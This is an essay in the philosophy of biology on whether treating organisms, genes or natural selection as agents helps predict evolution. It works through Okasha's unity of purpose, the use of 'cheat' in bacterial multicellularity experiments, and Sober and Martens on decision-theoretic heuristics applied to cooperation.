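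The paper does contain a more promising example of biologists going wrong. Fletcher and Doebeli name several who had recently claimed that altruism can evolve only through kin selection, in which help goes to relatives who carry the same gene. They trace the confusion to Hamilton, who wrote in 1964 of a gene that causes its bearers to benefit their relatives. They point out that his wording could suggest that the gene controls where the help goes, which usually depends on how the population is arranged. Godfrey-Smith could have used this to show agential thinking misleading real biologists. But Fletcher and Doebeli mainly blame the way biologists count help. Biologists can count it either when it leaves the giver or when it reaches the receiver, and some had mistaken one way of counting for the cause of altruism.

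The thought experiment also has a weakness, which anyone who imagines the bacterium as a selfish agent will quickly notice. Suppose a mutation stops an Ab bacterium from helping, but the experimenter, who looks only for gene A, still gives it an aB partner. The mutant now scores 13 and its partner 9. *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers* found the same problem in a model of help between two species. When assortment depended on a single gene in each species, selection always favoured genes that suppressed helping, so the help didn't last. When assortment depended on the whole genome, helping could survive if assortment was stronger than the ratio of cost to benefit.

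Godfrey-Smith can accept all this, because his own question about what would happen to a new mutation leads to the same result. Imagining an agent helps us think of the mutation, and we use the population model to work out whether it will spread. If biologists always used agential thinking this way, he would have little to object to.

### Bacteria that biologists called cheats

Veit agreed with Dennett that the case against agential thinking needed examples from real science. His main example comes from *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014), which reports an experiment on how single cells might have become many-celled organisms.

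The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally lives as separate, "smooth" cells. Mutants soon appear in a glass of still broth that produce excess glue, so their daughter cells stick together. These "wrinkly" cells form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making glue uses resources, however, and further mutations produce smooth cells that live in the mat without making any. These cells, which biologists call cheats, multiply until the mat falls apart.

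Many biologists had concluded that early groups of cells needed a way to suppress cheats. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats might instead have been how the groups reproduced. A mat can't make another mat by itself, but a smooth cell can leave, multiply, and produce wrinkly mutants that build a new one. The cheats would then function like eggs and sperm.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested whether such a life cycle could evolve. Each line began with a single type of wrinkly cell, which had six days to form a mat. If the mat was intact and contained smooth cells, the researchers moved only the smooth cells to fresh broth. These had three days to produce wrinkly cells, and the most common wrinkly type founded the next generation. In a first attempt, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, usually because they hadn't produced smooth cells in time.

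The researchers then divided 120 lines into fifteen groups of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same group, so successful lines could multiply. They ran this "cheat-embracing" regime for ten generations alongside a "cheat-purging" regime, which was the same except that they passed on wrinkly cells and discarded the smooth ones.

They measured the fitness of a line by how many new mats it produced in competition with a marked strain, and the fitness of its cells by how many cells its mats contained. In the cheat-embracing regime, lines became fitter than their ancestors (p = 0.039) while their cells became less fit (p = 0.0027). In the cheat-purging regime, both the lines (p < 0.0001) and their cells (p = 0.036) became fitter, and the researchers could explain the success of the lines entirely by the success of their cells.

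The best line in the cheat-embracing regime had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation had raised its mutation rate, and copying errors kept adding or removing one letter in a gene involved in making mats, which turned the gene off and on. When the researchers reversed the first mutation, the line changed between its two forms more slowly and less reliably. The switch evolved in only one of the fifteen groups. In the cheat-purging regime, fewer lines produced smooth cells than their ancestors had, and those that did took longer.

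Veit says that the cheat-embracing life cycle gave groups a higher fitness than the cheat-purging one, but the experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers compared each regime with its own ancestors and used a different marked strain for each. The lines surprisingly improved while their cells got worse, but we would expect this if selection had begun to act on whole lines.

Veit argues that the word "cheat" kept biologists from seeing this possibility. Once we call a cell a cheat, we think of it as a problem to solve and are less likely to ask whether the group could use it. He also takes an example from the biologist Corina Tarnita. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms spore-bearing bodies when it starves, and one "cheating" strain could produce spores only by joining with other strains. In the laboratory, this strain evolved to produce spores alone and outdid the others, through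 new mutations that didn't simply repair its old defects. Tarnita recommends "producer" and "non-producer" instead.

Some of the evidence supports Veit. Hammerschmidt and colleagues note that, by conventional wisdom, the cheat-purging regime should have done better. But neither Veit nor Tarnita names a biologist who thought of the idea and dismissed it because of the word "cheat". Biologists also had a plainer reason to see the smooth cells as a problem, since these cells destroy mats, and they would have been led to the same conclusion if they had called them "non-producers" instead.

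The word "cheat" also didn't prevent Rainey and Kerr from having the idea. They called their 2010 paper "Cheats as first propagules", and the 2014 paper uses "cheat" throughout. In Innovations Report's *From single cells to multicellular life*, Rainey suggested that eggs and sperm may have evolved from "selfish cheating cells". He also described selection as an agent, saying in *The origins of multicellular life* (2014) that such life cycles give it "a machine-like entity with which it can really work".

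Veit leaves open whether the mistake was calling these cells cheats or thinking about agents at all. Calling them cheats seems the more likely mistake. The word describes what a cell does, taking a benefit without contributing, but it also condemns the cell, and only the condemnation suggests that a group would be better off without it. A biologist who imagined the mat as an agent that wants offspring would ask how it could get them, and might well notice that the smooth cells are the ones that can leave. Agential thinking could therefore have led to Rainey and Kerr's idea as easily as it could have hidden it.

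Metaphors without agents can cause trouble too. The 2014 paper described the fitness of lines as having become "decoupled" from that of their cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), who include three of the four researchers behind that paper, have since examined the limits of this metaphor in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*.

The more recent *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* starts from the surroundings instead of from cheats. If cells grow in separate clumps around the reeds in a pond, for example, the reeds can keep the groups apart until selection begins to act on whole groups. The paper calls these groups of cells "unwitting players". This is still agential language, but it doesn't judge any of the cells, so it is hard to see which hypothesis it could hide.

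## Okasha on treating organisms, but not selection, as agents

Godfrey-Smith thought that describing evolution in terms of agents was a trap, while Dennett found it useful almost everywhere. Samir Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, takes a position between them in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He asks whether agential thinking only reflects the human habit of seeing purposes where there are none, or whether something in evolution justifies it. He answers "a bit of both", a phrase the philosopher Robert Wilson quotes in his 2019 review of the book.

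### What selection makes and what selection is

In type 1 agential thinking, we treat something that natural selection has produced, usually an organism, as an agent with a goal, as when we say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. In type 2, we treat natural selection itself as the agent, as when we say that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines. Dennett used both types. The bird's soliloquy about its broken wing was type 1, and Mother Nature's choice of four eggs was type 2.

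Okasha accepts much of type 1 thinking, which treats organisms as agents, but distrusts type 2, which treats natural selection as an agent. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) says that Darwinism requires us to deny that evolution has a goal, but still lets us say that the organisms it produces have goals.

Even type 1 is usually a metaphor. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say they want to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want anything of the kind. The "goal" refers to what the behaviour evolved to achieve, not to anything going on inside the bee.

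Okasha argues that we can't talk only about functions, because functions belong to traits and goals belong to whole organisms. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, for example, but the meerkat is the one that wants to warn its companions. When we describe the meerkat as an agent, we imply that its traits work towards the same end. This could be false, and a list of the traits' functions doesn't imply it.

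### Unity of purpose

Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. An organism meets it if its traits evolved because they all contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). He compares this with how we understand people. We can tolerate some inconsistency, but if someone's aims conflict too much, or their actions keep working against their aims, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

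Organisms sometimes fail the condition. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than other males. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, which all the surviving sperm carry. The fly's sperm production therefore partly works against the reproduction that its courtship serves.

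Parasites can also make an organism's behaviour serve conflicting goals. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. During the day, the ant forages as usual. We can't explain both behaviours by what is good for the ant.

Okasha also imagines a mouse gene that makes mothers kill any pups without a copy of it. The gene could spread, and we could explain why, but we couldn't explain the killing by saying that the mother wants surviving offspring.

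Such conflicts occur in many species, but organisms have ways of suppressing them. For example, the process that makes eggs and sperm usually gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Okasha thinks this suppression is why agential thinking works so often. Most organisms are unified enough for us to treat them as agents, and their unity is a real pattern that we would miss if we considered their traits one at a time.

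### Whether selection maximises fitness

If natural selection were an agent, its most obvious goal would be to make organisms as fit as possible. Several biologists have looked for a mathematical result that would support this idea. Sewall Wright pictured populations climbing hills in a landscape where height represents fitness. R. A. Fisher proved what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Alan Grafen has more recently tried to link selection formally to the choices of an agent that maximises something. Okasha examined all three and found no general theorem that selection maximises fitness. It does so in some models, but they depend on assumptions that often fail.

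Sickle-cell anaemia is a familiar example. The fitnesses below are illustrative, for a place with malaria where people choose partners without regard to this gene.

| Copies of the sickle gene | Fitness | Share of newborns once the gene is stable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 73.5% |
| One | 1 | 24.5% |
| Two | 0.1 | 2.0% |

While the sickle gene is rare, nearly everyone with it has only one copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies, and few of them survive. The gains and losses balance when the gene's frequency is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.9), or about 14 per cent. Average fitness is then about 0.87.

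The fittest genotype, which has one copy, can never spread to the whole population. If everybody had one copy, average fitness would be 1, but only for a generation. A quarter of their children would have no copies and another quarter would have two, so the children's average would be about 0.74. A chooser who wanted everyone to be as fit as possible would give each person one copy, but selection cannot do this.

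A defender of type 2 thinking could still argue that Mother Nature perhaps does as well as she can under these rules of inheritance, since selection has raised average fitness from 0.85, the value without the sickle gene, to 0.87, the highest level the rules allow it to maintain.

This defence doesn't work for a forest in which trees compete for light. The numbers are again only illustrative. A short tree among short trees scores 10, and a tall tree among short ones scores 11, because the extra light more than makes up for the resources needed to grow a long trunk. A tall tree among tall trees needs the same resources but gets little extra light, so it scores 8. A short tree among tall ones is in the shade and scores 7.

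Suppose that scores change in proportion to how many of the trees are tall. A tall tree then always scores one more than a short one, so tallness spreads. When half the trees are tall, tall trees score 9.5 and short ones 8.5, for an average of 9. Once all the trees are tall, the average falls to 8. Selection has favoured the better competitor at every step, but the average tree is worse off than when all the trees were short, so the case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

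Type 1 thinking correctly predicts that trees in the forest will evolve to be tall, because being tall is always best for a particular tree. If we thought of selection as an agent trying to make trees as fit as possible, we would wrongly predict short trees. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of thinking apart, as Okasha does.

Fisher's theorem is consistent with the forest too. On the usual modern reading, it concerns only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection. If a tenth of the forest changes from short to tall, the advantage of being tall adds 0.1 to average fitness. This direct contribution is positive, as the theorem requires, but the extra shade subtracts 0.3, so average fitness falls by 0.2.

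Okasha concludes that biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted must justify this with evidence, because no theorem establishes it.

### Queller and Birch on genes

Sickle-cell anaemia looks like a difficulty for type 1 thinking as well, because we can't explain the gene's frequency by what would be best for a person. David Queller had already answered this in 2011, in the exchange on Godfrey-Smith's book with Dennett and colleagues. He thought strategic thinking suits the case very well if we apply it to genes instead of people. Each version of the gene has a partner in every body. The sickle version does well when its partner is normal and badly when its partner is another copy of itself.

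For the same reason, *Hawk Dove*, a teaching handout, treats the two versions of the gene as players in a game. With the fitnesses in the table, a rare sickle gene is almost always paired with a normal one and has an average fitness of nearly 1, while a normal gene averages about 0.85. When the sickle gene's frequency is 14 per cent, both average 0.87, so neither becomes more common.

Queller admitted that we can't reason like this until we know how the two versions of the gene affect the blood, but he pointed out that a full mathematical model would also go wrong without that knowledge. His reply successfully defends type 1 thinking, since selection also acts on and shapes genes. It doesn't defend type 2 thinking, because nobody would choose, for the population as a whole, a balance between the two versions that leaves some children with a fatal disease.

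Okasha also accepts that genes can sometimes count as agents. His three grounds for treating something as an agent are that it pursues goals, that it behaves flexibly, and that it has adaptations. Genes meet only the last, but he thinks this is enough.

Jonathan Birch disagrees in a 2019 review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, but nobody finds it useful to treat a watch as an agent. Birch thinks we treat organisms as agents because they behave flexibly and so have something like choices to make. He thinks we treat genes as agents to simplify. It is hard to picture versions of a gene becoming more or less common in a population, so we imagine a single gene trying out different versions and keeping the best. Birch calls this more of a fiction than treating an animal as an agent.

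The watch is a good objection to the idea that adaptations with a common purpose are enough to treat something as an agent. But Birch's own proposal fits animals better than the cactus, which does very little that looks like choosing, yet biologists also talk about plants' strategies.

Birch also discusses a case in which selection favours what a sensible organism would reject. Type A organisms have either one offspring or nine, with equal chances, and type B organisms have either one or eight. Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would choose to be type A. But the weather decides the outcome for all the A organisms at once, while each B organism's outcome is independent, so the B organisms average 4.5 offspring every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the A organisms multiply by 9 and the B organisms by about 20.

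Okasha uses such cases to show that what evolves can differ from what is rational. Birch sees in them a conflict between the organism, which would do better on average as type A, and the gene, which does better if its carriers don't all fail together. If he is right, an organism can lack unity of purpose even when none of its genes is harming its body. The condition would then be harder to check than the examples of the fly and the ant suggest.

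### Gardner on agents as tools

The biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, complains that Okasha spends too long asking whether organisms resemble agents and not long enough on how biologists use the idea. All models contain falsehoods. Biologists who study cycles in rabbit populations, for example, may treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. Nobody thinks a rabbit population really has an imaginary part, but the method is good if it helps produce testable predictions.

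Gardner thinks the concept of an agent is useful because biologists often predict a trait by working out its optimum. A trait can have an optimum only in relation to a goal, so the biologist has to say whose goal it is. The biologist can do this without assuming that the trait has reached its optimum, or even that it is an adaptation. For example, a biologist could work out the best height for a tree in a dense wood and in an open field, then test whether trees differ in the predicted direction, while accepting that no tree is exactly the best height.

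Gardner thinks this is also why Fisher's theorem matters. He takes it to show that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is to maximise its fitness, not that organisms become perfectly adapted. When relatives affect one another, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. A group can be an agent only if there is little or no selection among its members.

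Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher, as Veit (2021) reports in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*. The forest partly supports Gardner, because the part of the change that the theorem describes is each tree's advantage from being tall. But the theorem is about differences in fitness between individuals. The fruit fly's X chromosome spreads by killing other sperm within a single individual, and a biologist who assumed that the fly was the agent would get this wrong. Gardner therefore needs something like Okasha's condition to know when his tool will work.

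Gardner's argument, too, is only about type 1. He defends treating organisms, and sometimes genes and groups, as agents, which does not require selection to have a goal of its own.

### Wilson on how much unity is enough

Wilson doubts that we can use unity of purpose to decide which things to treat as agents. If every trait must have evolved for the organism's fitness, hardly any organism qualifies, because most have some genes that work against the rest. Okasha is less strict and allows minor conflicts. But then unity is a matter of degree, and Wilson asks why a particular conflict should make us treat the genes, rather than the organism, as agents.

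Okasha discusses flowering plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, stop some individuals from producing working pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through the seed, so pollen is of no use to these genes. He concludes that male sterility is the genes' goal and not the plant's. Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, or has decided to put up with sterility. People put up with many things that don't suit them, and we still think of them as agents.

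Wilson makes a similar point about fire ants. Workers with one version of a certain gene kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. We could say that the gene is getting rid of its rival. But killing queens is also a behaviour of whole ants, and Wilson sees no reason we couldn't treat the ants as the agents.

Wilson is right that we can always describe the organism as the agent, but doing so doesn't always help us understand what happened. Saying that the plant tolerates sterility doesn't explain why it became sterile, whereas the way mitochondria are inherited does. That description would also make it surprising that many plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore the pollen. We would expect such genes if nuclear and mitochondrial genes have different interests, since nuclear genes can spread through pollen.

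So unity of purpose can still be useful without a sharp boundary. It gives us reason to be careful about treating an organism as an agent when its parts reach the next generation by different routes, but we can't use it to decide how much conflict is too much. Okasha's claim that treating a disunited organism as an agent will hinder our understanding is too strong, because treating the infected ant as an agent still helps us understand how it finds food.

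### Later work on biological agency

Since 2018, many philosophers and biologists have asked what it means to call an organism an agent. Okasha has separated two reasons for treating organisms as agents. It may help us say what makes them different from genes, organs and species, and it may help us explain how organisms' behaviour evolved. His book was mainly concerned with the second reason.

Okasha has also distinguished several meanings of "agent". As Moss (2024) explains in *Concepts of Agency*, the least demanding requires only that the force moving a thing come from inside it, while the most demanding requires that the action express an intention the agent already had. A swimming bacterium is an agent in the first sense but presumably not in the second. Other meanings fall between these two and involve some standard by which the agent can do well or badly.

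Some recent writers make much bolder claims than Okasha. They hold that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity to determine their own activity that neither their internal mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, find this idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that their target is too broad, though he agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence.

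Their criticism mostly doesn't affect Okasha's position. He relies on natural selection to explain why organisms look like agents, so he doesn't need a kind of agency that selection can't explain.

### Whether Dennett needed maximisation

Dennett reviewed Okasha's book in 2019 and liked it. Veit quotes Dennett's prediction that it "might well become the consensus classic text" for biologists who can't resist talking about functions and agents. Veit doubts it will, because most biologists don't find such talk controversial enough to want a book about it. He adds that another reviewer, the philosopher Hannah Rubin, defended type 2 thinking.

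Dennett could be generous because he had never claimed that selection maximises fitness. In 1993 he said that there were no guarantees, even for the snails with their castrating parasite. In the 2011 exchange, he noted that populations can get stuck on inefficient designs when no series of small improvements leads to a better one. He also listed the tragedy of the commons among the things the intentional stance helps us understand. In that story, each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture until the pasture is ruined, and much the same happens to the trees.

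The intentional stance doesn't require perfection, since a chess computer that sometimes plays badly is still an intentional system. Dennett could therefore accept that there is no theorem that selection maximises fitness and still talk about Mother Nature. He could treat sickle-cell anaemia as the work of a chooser who does her best under awkward rules.

The forest is harder for him to explain this way. Even his dull engineer would notice that every change was making things worse. The herders don't help, because they are separate agents with separate interests. The story shows that we can understand the trees by treating each one as an agent (type 1), but it gives no reason to add another agent who wants the whole forest to turn out as it does.

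Dennett could say that we have mistaken Mother Nature's goal. Perhaps she wants each tree to outdo its neighbours and doesn't care about the average. That goal gives the right prediction, but we chose it only after working out that tall trees would outcompete short ones. To pass Dennett's own betting test, we would have to say what she wants before working that out, and be right often enough. This requirement is weaker than maximisation, and whether selection meets it depends on how often cases like the forest occur.

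## Whether treating selection as a chooser predicts what evolves

Dennett's test for treating something as an agent was whether doing so helps us predict what it will do. In 1998, Elliott Sober applied a similar test to evolution in a chapter on how it differs from deliberation. He examined what he called the heuristic of personification, in which we predict which of several traits will evolve by asking which one a rational agent would choose if it wanted to be as fit as possible. Biologists often reason this way, and often successfully, but Sober argued that the heuristic can fail when organisms affect one another's fitness.

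### Sons when males are scarce

The heuristic works especially well for Fisher's sex-ratio model, which Sober used to show that a general explanation can do without beliefs and desires. If 20 males and 80 females have 800 offspring, the average male has 40 and the average female has 10. A parent who could choose the sex of ten young and wanted as many grandchildren as possible should choose sons. If males were still as scarce when the young grew up, ten sons would have about 400 offspring and ten daughters about 100. Selection does favour parents that produce sons, until the sexes are equally common and sons have no more offspring on average than daughters.

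We could have predicted this without imagining a parent who chooses. To work out what the parent would choose, we had to know how many offspring sons and daughters have, and from those two numbers we can already infer that a heritable tendency to produce sons will spread. Fisher didn't put the argument in terms of players and strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, R. C. Lewontin made the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology in 1961, three decades after Fisher published his argument.

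The imagined parent is more useful in less familiar situations. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs in the pupa of a fly, and the young mate with one another before the females fly away. If only one mother has used the pupa, her sons compete only with their brothers for mates. A mother who wanted grandchildren would have just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, and more if another wasp had laid eggs in the same pupa. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton predicted broods with few males, and biologists have since found that such wasps produce mostly daughters when they are alone and a larger share of sons when they are not. We can get the same result by counting grandchildren, but asking what the mother would want quickly shows us which grandchildren to count.

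### An agent who never cooperates

Sober's main counterexample was the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version in which Rose and Bill each have a cap. Each is better off keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they swapped.

In the biological version, organisms meet once, in pairs. Suppose each starts with a fitness of 10, and a cooperator gives up 1 to add 4 to its partner's. A defector is an organism that doesn't cooperate.

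| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 13 | 9 |
| Fitness of a defector | 14 | 10 |

According to the dominance principle, if one option is better whatever the other player does, a rational agent will choose it. Defecting gives 14 instead of 13 with a cooperative partner, and 10 instead of 9 with an uncooperative one. So the agent defects, and the heuristic predicts that defection will evolve.

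Selection depends on how cooperators and defectors do on average, and the two may meet different partners. If relatives live close together, for example, cooperators will meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. Suppose each individual starts with a payoff of 10, loses 1 if it cooperates, and gains 4 if its partner cooperates. If cooperators have a 0.7 chance of a cooperative partner and defectors have a 0.3 chance, cooperators average 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 11.8 and defectors average 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 11.2. Cooperation spreads, although every cooperator would have done better by defecting with the partner it had.

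If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, cooperators average 11.4 and defectors 11.6, so defection spreads. As with Fletcher and Doebeli's bacteria, cooperation spreads only if the difference between the two chances is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is a quarter here.

This failure is more serious for the heuristic than a case like sickle-cell anaemia, in which the rules of inheritance prevent the fittest type from taking over. Here we can assume that the population is huge and that offspring are exact copies of their parents. The type with the higher average fitness then spreads, but the agent still picks the other one.

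### Games with a known end

Sober's second argument concerns two players who know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play together. Suppose there are ten. A rational player will defect in the tenth round, because the other has no chance to respond. If both players know this, cooperating in the ninth round can't affect the tenth, so they will defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so two players who know each other to be rational never cooperate.

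Selection can have a different result. Suppose some organisms in a population always defect and others play "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. With the same costs and benefits, two tit-for-tat players gain 30 each over ten rounds, while two defectors gain nothing. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and the defector gains 4. Even if they pair at random, tit for tat does better on average once it makes up more than 1/27 of the population.

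The heuristic has a fairly good defence here. The agent who always defects was free to consider every possible way of playing and to reconsider after each round. An agent who can choose only once, between the two types that exist, will choose tit for tat too if more than one in 27 of the possible partners play it.

The population may also follow the agent's reasoning if the right mutants appear. A mutant that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects gains 31 against a tit-for-tat player, while tit-for-tat players gain 30 against one another, so the mutant spreads. A mutant that starts defecting one round earlier can then replace it, and so on back to the first round. But each step has to wait for a mutation, whereas a person can think through all ten in a minute.

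A third difference is that someone who is deliberating can consider actions nobody has ever taken, while selection can act only on variants that exist. Sober's lecture *Evolution and Optimality* (1996) explains that biologists who look for the optimal trait expect the fittest of the available traits to evolve, so they don't expect zebras to evolve machine guns against lions. Users of the heuristic can respect this limit by giving the imagined agent a short list of options, but drawing up the list requires knowledge of the animals and their possible mutations, which the agent can't supply.

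### Treating one's own choice as evidence

In 2011 the philosopher Johannes Martens replied to Sober's argument about the one-shot game. He thought Sober had given the imagined agent the wrong decision rule. With a different rule, he argued, the heuristic predicts correctly wherever cooperation can evolve.

Causal and evidential decision theory differ in how they treat the connection between an act and the state of the world. People who have just made a doctor's appointment are more likely to be ill than people who haven't, so a friend who hears about the appointment has some reason to worry. But cancelling it wouldn't make the patient healthier. In causal decision theory, we should judge an act only by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that outcomes must depend on the act in a way that is "causal rather than merely evidential".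 In evidential decision theory, we should judge an act by what we would expect if we learned that we had done it. Its defenders say that this doesn't mean avoiding doctors, because patients already know their symptoms and learn nothing more about their health from deciding to go.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choice has no effect on the partner. Suppose half the population cooperates and the agent knows nothing else about the partner. An agent who follows the causal rule expects 11 from cooperating and 12 from defecting, so it defects. Its expected gain from defecting would be 1 however common cooperators were. An agent who follows the evidential rule considers that cooperators have a 0.7 chance of a cooperative partner and defectors only a 0.3 chance. It expects 11.8 from cooperating and 11.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, it defects. The evidential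 agent's choice correctly predicts what evolves in both cases.

Sober knew that philosophers disagree about the dominance principle, and he accepted that the one-shot game is a counterexample to the heuristic only if the principle is a correct rule for rational agents.

The evidential rule works because its formula is the same as the formula for fitness, a connection the philosopher Brian Skyrms had already pointed out in 1994 in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*. In the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory, an agent weights each outcome by the probability of the circumstances, regardless of the act. We calculate fitness the same way when organisms pair at random. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* instead uses the probability of the circumstances given the act, which matches how we calculate fitness when some types tend to meet each other. Skyrms therefore concluded that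 Jeffrey's theory was the right framework for such cases.

Jeffrey later revised his theory to respect dominance by requiring that a choice still look best once the agent has settled on it. Martens mentions this to show that someone can adopt Jeffrey's theory without giving up the dominance principle. But the revised rule would bring back the wrong prediction. An agent who had settled on cooperating would expect a 0.7 chance of a cooperative partner and see that switching to defection now would raise the expected result from 11.8 to 12.8, so the agent would defect. Skyrms used a variant of Jeffrey's requirement, adapted to evolution, to describe which populations are stable.

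We could also keep the causal rule and change what the agent wants. In the first example, a cooperator's chance of a cooperative partner is 0.4 higher than a defector's, and we can treat this difference as a measure of how closely partners are related. If the agent values a partner's offspring at 0.4 of its own, cooperating loses 1 and brings 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The net gain of 0.6 equals the difference between 11.8 and 11.2. This way of counting is Hamilton's inclusive fitness, which Martens later compared to causal decision theory. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that inclusive fitness separates the causes of altruism's evolution more clearly than a mathematically equivalent method that counts an organism's own offspring.

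So we can correctly predict what evolves by imagining either a selfish agent who treats its own choice as evidence or a caring agent who considers only consequences. The evolution of cooperation gives us no reason to prefer one description to the other.

### Whether the agent adds a prediction

If we may change the agent's rule or aims whenever its choice doesn't match what evolves, the heuristic can never fail, and its successes mean little. Martens partly answers this objection by using the evidential rule for every population. The rule predicts cooperation in some populations and defection in others.

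Changing the agent's aims has worked less well. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, discusses a method that Martens and Okasha proposed in 2016. They work out the conditions under which each trait will evolve, then check whether rational agents with certain aims would choose that trait under the same conditions. If so, natural selection makes organisms behave as if they had those aims.

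Inclusive fitness passes this check in the prisoner's dilemma above but fails it in other games. In one of Paternotte's examples, two individuals of type H get 2 each, two of type L get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. Suppose 30 per cent of the population are H, and a quarter of individuals are paired with their own type while the rest pair at random. An H then has a 0.475 chance of meeting another H and averages 0.95. An L averages 0.775, so H spreads.

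An agent who wanted to maximise inclusive fitness would choose L. With a 30 per cent chance that the partner is H, H is worth 0.6 and L is worth 0.7. Caring about the partner doesn't change this, because matched partners always get the same amount.

Okasha and Martens solved this kind of problem with a formula from the biologist Alan Grafen. The agent gives some weight to the result it would get if its partner made the same choice, and the remaining weight to the result with its actual partner. If the first weight is a quarter, the agent expects 0.95 from H and 0.775 from L. These equal the average fitnesses of the two types, and Paternotte proves that they match in every game with two players and two options.

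Paternotte also offers a game with three types as a counterexample to the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula fails. He argues that whether the most cooperative type is stable depends on how closely partners are related, while the agent would be content with that type regardless. By his own calculations, however, this type does best whenever the gene for cooperating has a frequency above one half, however closely partners are related. A population made up of it is therefore always stable, as the agent's choice suggests. Still, the proof covers only games with two options. Paternotte also points out that the method doesn't include a way to choose which aims to try next if the familiar ones fail.

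For two options, then, we can specify a reliable method in advance. But it is the same as the fitness calculation, so it gives us no further information. To use it, we need to know the fitness losses and gains and how likely each type is to meet the other. Anyone who knows these can work out which type is fitter without imagining an agent. By contrast, the intentional stance lets us predict a chess computer's moves without working through its program.

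We also have to know why cooperators meet one another. Dominance reasoning is right about the mutant in Fletcher and Doebeli's case, which stops helping but still gets a helpful partner. If cooperators meet because they are relatives, a mutant's descendants will often meet other defectors, and dominance reasoning can be wrong about them. Martens could reply that the agent should use the mutant's own chances of meeting a cooperator, but we would learn those chances by studying how the organisms meet, and could then predict what evolves directly from them.

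The heuristic can still be a good way to find a hypothesis. It worked well for the wasps, and biologists who start from what a mother would want may avoid many unpromising calculations. It is less reliable when organisms of the same kind tend to meet, because the selfish, calculating agent most people imagine will follow the dominance principle, and we can't correct that mistake without doing the biology first.

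### What Mother Nature would have chosen

The agent in Sober's heuristic is an organism choosing its own traits, so the heuristic is a form of type 1 agential thinking. Martens defends this form, and Okasha's work with him also concerns it. But in both of Sober's main examples, we get different answers if we ask instead what Mother Nature would choose for the population.

In the sex-ratio case, 80 females among a hundred adults have ten offspring each, 800 in total. If half the adults were male, the 50 females would have only 500. A chooser trying to maximize the population's reproduction would keep most of the adults female, as cattle farmers do when they keep only a few bulls. Selection instead increases the number of males until the sexes are equal in number. We predict this correctly if we imagine the chooser as a parent rather than a farmer.

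In the prisoner's dilemma, everybody has a fitness of 13 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, so a chooser who cared about average fitness would always pick cooperation. Provided that organisms continue to meet their own type to the same extent, this choice correctly predicts what evolves when cooperators have a 0.7 chance of a cooperative partner and defectors a 0.3 chance, but not when the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. This chooser is no more reliable a guide to what evolves than a selfish agent who always defects.

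Some biologists made this kind of mistake when they expected predators such as foxes to limit their breeding so that they wouldn't run out of prey. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* argues that these biologists began with an attractive picture of nature in harmony and then looked for a way selection could produce it. The mechanism they proposed was that groups that breed too much may starve. But within each group, foxes that hold back will usually leave fewer cubs than foxes that don't.

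Even if selection acts on groups, the result may not be what a person would choose. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many separate groups and bred repeatedly from the groups with the fewest adults. Group sizes fell, partly because the beetles ate one another's eggs and young. Someone imagining a wise manager of the beetles would probably not have thought of this solution.

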